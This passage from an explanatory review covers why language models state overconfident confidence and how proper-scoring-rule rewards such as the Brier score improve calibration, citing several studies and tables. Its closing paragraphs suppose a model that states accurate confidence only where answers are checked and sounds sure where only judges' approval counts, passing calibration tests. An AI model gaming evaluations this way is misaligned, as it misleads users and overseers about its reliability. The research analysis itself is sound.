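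Imitation may explain more than either. The assistants that Leng and colleagues started from had learned only from examples, yet they stated about 94% confidence while being right 57% of the time. This may be because people mostly write down answers they know or have looked up, and a model that copies their assured tone without having their knowledge will be overconfident. But developers often take their examples from other assistants, and if those assistants were trained on approval, imitation could pass on the effects of that training.

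Some observations help to separate these causes. If a model sounds very confident after imitation training alone, a reward can't be the direct cause. Grading only whether the final answer is right gives the same score with or without an "I think" in front of it, so such grading can explain why models seldom abstain but not why they leave hedges out of the answers they give. If a reward model scores the same wrong answer higher with "Confidence: 9" attached, training on its scores directly encourages that wording.

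The best evidence that approval is a cause comes from comparing two of Leng and colleagues' versions, which had the same starting assistants, training prompts and algorithm but different reward models. Average stated confidence was an estimated 98.0% with the original reward model and 90.7% with the retrained one. Imitation had already put these assistants' confidence far above their accuracy, and the original reward model raised it further.

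Only the approval explanation predicts that hedging will disappear faster on questions judges can't check than on equally uncertain questions they can check. Imitation gives no reason to expect a difference, and grading against an answer key detects errors equally well on both. Chandna and colleagues varied what the reward model could check, but they measured accuracy, not hedging, so this part of the premise is still supported only by the arithmetic.

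## What happens when training rewards accurate confidence

Several research teams have rewarded models for stating a confidence that matched how often they were right. Stated confidence became much better calibrated and usually better at separating right answers from wrong ones, often with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the confidence gap in the models they tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters, is largely a product of training rather than a fixed feature of capable models. But these rewards depend on knowing which answers were right, and judges in approval-based training often don't know.

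### The Brier score as a reward

Used as a reward, the Brier score costs a model (q − y)² for each answer, where q is its stated confidence and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%. The developer doesn't have to know p, only whether each answer was right.

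The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its true probability of being right. This depends on squaring the difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the penalty were |q − y|, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so it would do best by always reporting 0% or 100%. The adjusted reward that Leng and colleagues tested has the same flaw.

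The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalties have no upper limit. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The Brier score alone is a bad reward for a model that also chooses its answers. If the model states a confidence equal to p, the probability that its answer is correct, the average reward is −p(1 − p), which has a maximum of zero when p is 0 or 1. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

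Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by adding a point for a right answer:

R = y − (q − y)²

If the model states its true probability p of being right, its average reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

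Doubling the Brier penalty changes the average reward for honest confidence to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model gets more reward by giving up on those questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with different rewards to test whether this happens. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, in which the researchers had removed some of the paragraphs at random.

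| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the unbalanced rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" and stated zero confidence. A user might welcome that on a question the model would probably get wrong, but the model also did this on many easy questions it could have answered. But the incentive doesn't fully determine the outcome. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of advanced mathematics problems but barely changed it on an easier set, even on the problems in the easier set that the model usually got wrong.

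Damani and colleagues trained base Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, once with the correctness reward alone and once with the Brier term added. They tested both trained models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
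| Base model, no reward | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not convey. Adding the Brier term raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69, almost as high as the 0.72 for token probabilities after training on correctness alone.

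The reward evidently accounts for most of the difference, though part could be due to practice, because the version trained on correctness alone never had to state its confidence during training. The Brier version also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues therefore asked the correctness-only version to write the same kind of analysis, but its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier version's ECE was still only 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

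### Training the confidence alone

Another way to stop a model from gaming the score is to fix its answer before rewarding its confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an assistant based on Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence from 0 to 10. They rewarded only the confidence, using the logarithmic score, and capped the penalty to keep it finite. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, while the ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859.

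The trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than several measures of internal confidence. The AUROC was 0.821 for agreement among samples, 0.817 for a probe on the hidden states, and 0.780 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On the same questions, the two remedies by Leng and colleagues, which take their labels from preferences instead of an answer key, had AUROCs of only 0.527 and 0.544.

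Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, it gives a probability w_i to each number i from 0 to 100 as its next word. The training minimizes

Σ_i w_i × (y − i/100)²

Suppose p is 0.6 and the model is equally likely to output 20% or 100%. The average penalty is 0.40, and it falls to 0.24 if the model always outputs 60%. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the numbers it samples, while this method scores every possible number at each step.

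The next table compares how well the two methods carry over to unfamiliar questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on common-sense and medical questions. Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and tested on trivia, school mathematics, questions that need several implicit steps, and popular misconceptions.

| Method and assistant | ECE on the training set's subject | Average ECE on other sets |
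|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Doubt*, Llama 3 8B | 0.346 to 0.023 | 0.365 to 0.204 |
| *ConfTuner*, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 to 0.041 | 0.226 to 0.125 |
| *ConfTuner*, Ministral 8B | 0.677 to 0.103 | 0.380 to 0.210 |
| *ConfTuner*, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 to 0.421 | 0.315 to 0.254 |

Calibration improved on unfamiliar questions in every row. In all but the last row, it improved much less than on familiar questions. In the last row, the gains were small on both. The averages also include some failures. For *Rewarding Doubt*, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical questions but rose slightly on common-sense questions, from 0.282 to 0.293. The AUROC rose on both sets, to 0.665 and 0.639 respectively, but was still far below the 0.859 on trivia.

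Some evidence suggests that the training affects more than the choice of a number. Li and colleagues trained their models only on percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. These labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels from models trained by two earlier methods. But the models were still asked for their confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also hedge more in ordinary prose.

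Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared a model's internals before and after such training, using a reward algebraically the same as that of Damani and colleagues. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, the late layers favoured high confidence numbers for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, they favoured low numbers for many wrong answers. The model's internal representations otherwise changed little, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that pretraining had already produced. This fits Miao and Ungar's view that overconfidence arises when a model's internal confidence signal is not carried through to its stated confidence.

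### When the model always states the same number

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model produces. When Wang and colleagues asked three recent open models to solve mathematics problems and state their confidence, fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. The researchers call this starting distribution of stated confidence the "confidence prior" and show that it slows learning.

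If a model has a probability π_i of stating the confidence c_i, the push that training gives to the raw score behind that choice is

π_i × (u_i − J)

where u_i is the average reward for stating c_i and J is the average over everything the model might state. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% only once in a hundred times, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each number half of the time. The right behaviour earns more, but the model hardly ever tries it.

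Wang and colleagues then trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly switched between a few high confidence values. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

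The researchers' solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

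| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination did best on every measure in the table. The reward alone also raised the AUROC on the test sets, from 0.719 to 0.824 in mathematics, so the narrow starting range slowed learning but didn't prevent it. Supervised training alone lowered the AUROC on other subjects below the released model's, even though the ECE improved.

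Other studies have found the same clustering of stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the clustering persists under the reward from Damani and colleagues and under DCPO, a method that separates the training signals for reasoning and confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which introduced DCPO, reports that the method improved calibration in models as large as Qwen3-14B while keeping accuracy competitive. These results are compatible because a model that states only a few numbers can still have a low ECE if those numbers are right on average.

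The reward may also work less well on very hard problems. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for school students, stated confidence after training with the Brier term had an ECE of at least 0.243, while a probe on the hidden states of the same model trained for correctness alone had an ECE of 0.108. On an easier set of problems, stated confidence did better, with an ECE of 0.065 against the probe's 0.203. Giving more weight to the Brier term generally improved calibration but lowered accuracy, so the lack of a trade-off that Damani and colleagues found may not hold everywhere.

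Supervised training can fail for a simpler reason, as *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows for Gemma 3 4B. The preregistered plan was to sample ten answers to each trivia question and teach the model to state the share that were right. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, the study kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

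A second, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. Training on the same targets in shuffled order left it at 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each target to its question. But the model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time at 5% confidence and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so both values were too extreme. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training.

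The failed version resembles ordinary imitation training, which probably also includes few examples of doubt.

### Confident and consistent errors

A model trained to predict its own accuracy could be reading its internal confidence or learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, distinguished these possibilities in ten open models. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. The prediction came from a small readout of the hidden states, and training minimized its squared error.

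The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words correlated at 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the readout correlated at 0.73.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the models' answer consistency. If a model spreads its probability over M options with entropy H, its consistency is

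1 − H / log(M)

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. High consistency usually goes with high accuracy, but a model can also be consistently wrong. For example, a model that puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its accuracy was lower on many questions.

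In arithmetic, the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than the medical ones were. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency there too. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy.

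This helps explain why the training methods work much better on familiar subjects. On subjects close to the training data, the model can learn from the answer key which questions it gets wrong, even when it is fully confident. On other subjects, it can rely only on the consistency of its own answers, which is a form of internal confidence. Training can then make expressed confidence match internal confidence, so that users are warned when the model is guessing, but they still get no warning of errors it makes with high internal confidence.

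The experiment used small models that answered without written reasoning. Reasoning might have let them find contradictions and catch some firmly held mistakes. After training, the models could predict their accuracy but could no longer answer questions, so the experiment shows what models can learn about their errors, not how an assistant would behave.

### When approval supplies the label

All of the successful methods above used an answer key. If the label instead records whether a judge approved of the answer, a proper scoring rule teaches the model the probability of approval. In the previous section's calculation, where the judge notices a share d of the errors, that probability is

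1 − (1 − p)d

For p = 0.6 and d = 0.3, a perfectly trained model's expressed confidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, even though its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Chance that the answer is right | Stated if the judge notices all errors | Half of errors | 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 79% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

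With approval as the label, the Brier score gives an honest confidence of 60% a higher average penalty (0.184) than an overstated confidence of 88% (0.106). The developer would see no sign of trouble. The ECE measured from the judge's verdicts is zero, because the judge approves of 88% of the answers given with 88% confidence.

This is still better than rewarding approval alone, which at d = 0.3 can reward the same assured wording for every answer. In the table, higher stated confidence always means a higher chance of being right. Anyone who knew that the judge noticed 30% of errors could convert a stated 88% back to the actual 60%, much as a record of past answers can be used to correct Model C's numbers.

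That correction fails if d differs between questions. In the previous section's example, the chances of approval were 91% for the easy question, 60% for the medium one and 79% for the hard one, so the model would state those numbers. It would express more confidence on the hard question than on the medium one, even though its answer to the hard question is less likely to be right. No single conversion of the numbers could fix this, and AUROC could get worse along with calibration.

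The reward would also affect which answer the model gives. If the judge's approval replaced correctness in the formula from Damani and colleagues, an answer's expected reward would be the square of its probability of approval. An answer that is 50% likely to be right, and whose errors the judge notices only 20% of the time, has a 90% chance of approval. An answer that is 80% likely to be right, and whose errors the judge always notices, has an 80% chance. The model would learn to give the less reliable answer and to state 90% confidence in it.

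None of these experiments tests this prediction directly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could supply the labels for their method, but did not try it. Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes may affect a model's confidence. The remedies by Leng and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they tie confidence to preferences, but their rewards differ from a proper scoring rule in other ways too, so we can't tell from their weak results how much of the problem came from the labels.

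### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Developers could avoid approval labels by rewarding accurate confidence only on questions with known answers, in the hope that the model will also express its confidence accurately on other questions. The transfer results partly support this idea. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model ranked its answers almost as well on unfamiliar datasets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its stated confidence was much less accurate, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21. When they trained on mathematics instead, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on other subjects. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) also transferred poorly after training on trivia alone.

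If the ranking carries over and only the numbers are wrong, a sample of checked answers is enough to correct the numbers. No such sample exists for questions that nobody can check. A judge could still use the ranking to decide which of those answers to distrust most, but could not tell whether answers marked "80%" are right 80% of the time or 50% of the time.

All of these tests used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score them. They therefore measured transfer between subjects, not from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. If uncheckable questions are also far from the training data, the findings by Yax and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence would follow its consistency. It would express low confidence in its guesses but high confidence in the mistakes it makes consistently. Such mistakes may be common on these questions, since the training text is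 more likely to contain uncorrected errors about them.

Researchers could get closer to the real case with questions that experts can check but ordinary judges can't. They would train a model on easy questions with an answer key, then use the experts' answers only to score its confidence on the hard ones. Questions about future events would also work, because nobody can check the answers until after training.

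A more realistic version would also reward the model for approval on the hard questions, since commercial assistants are trained both ways. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of question could learn to state accurate confidence where an answer key exists and to sound sure where only approval counts. It would then score well on calibration tests with known answers, but those scores would be no evidence that its confidence is accurate on questions that judges can't check.
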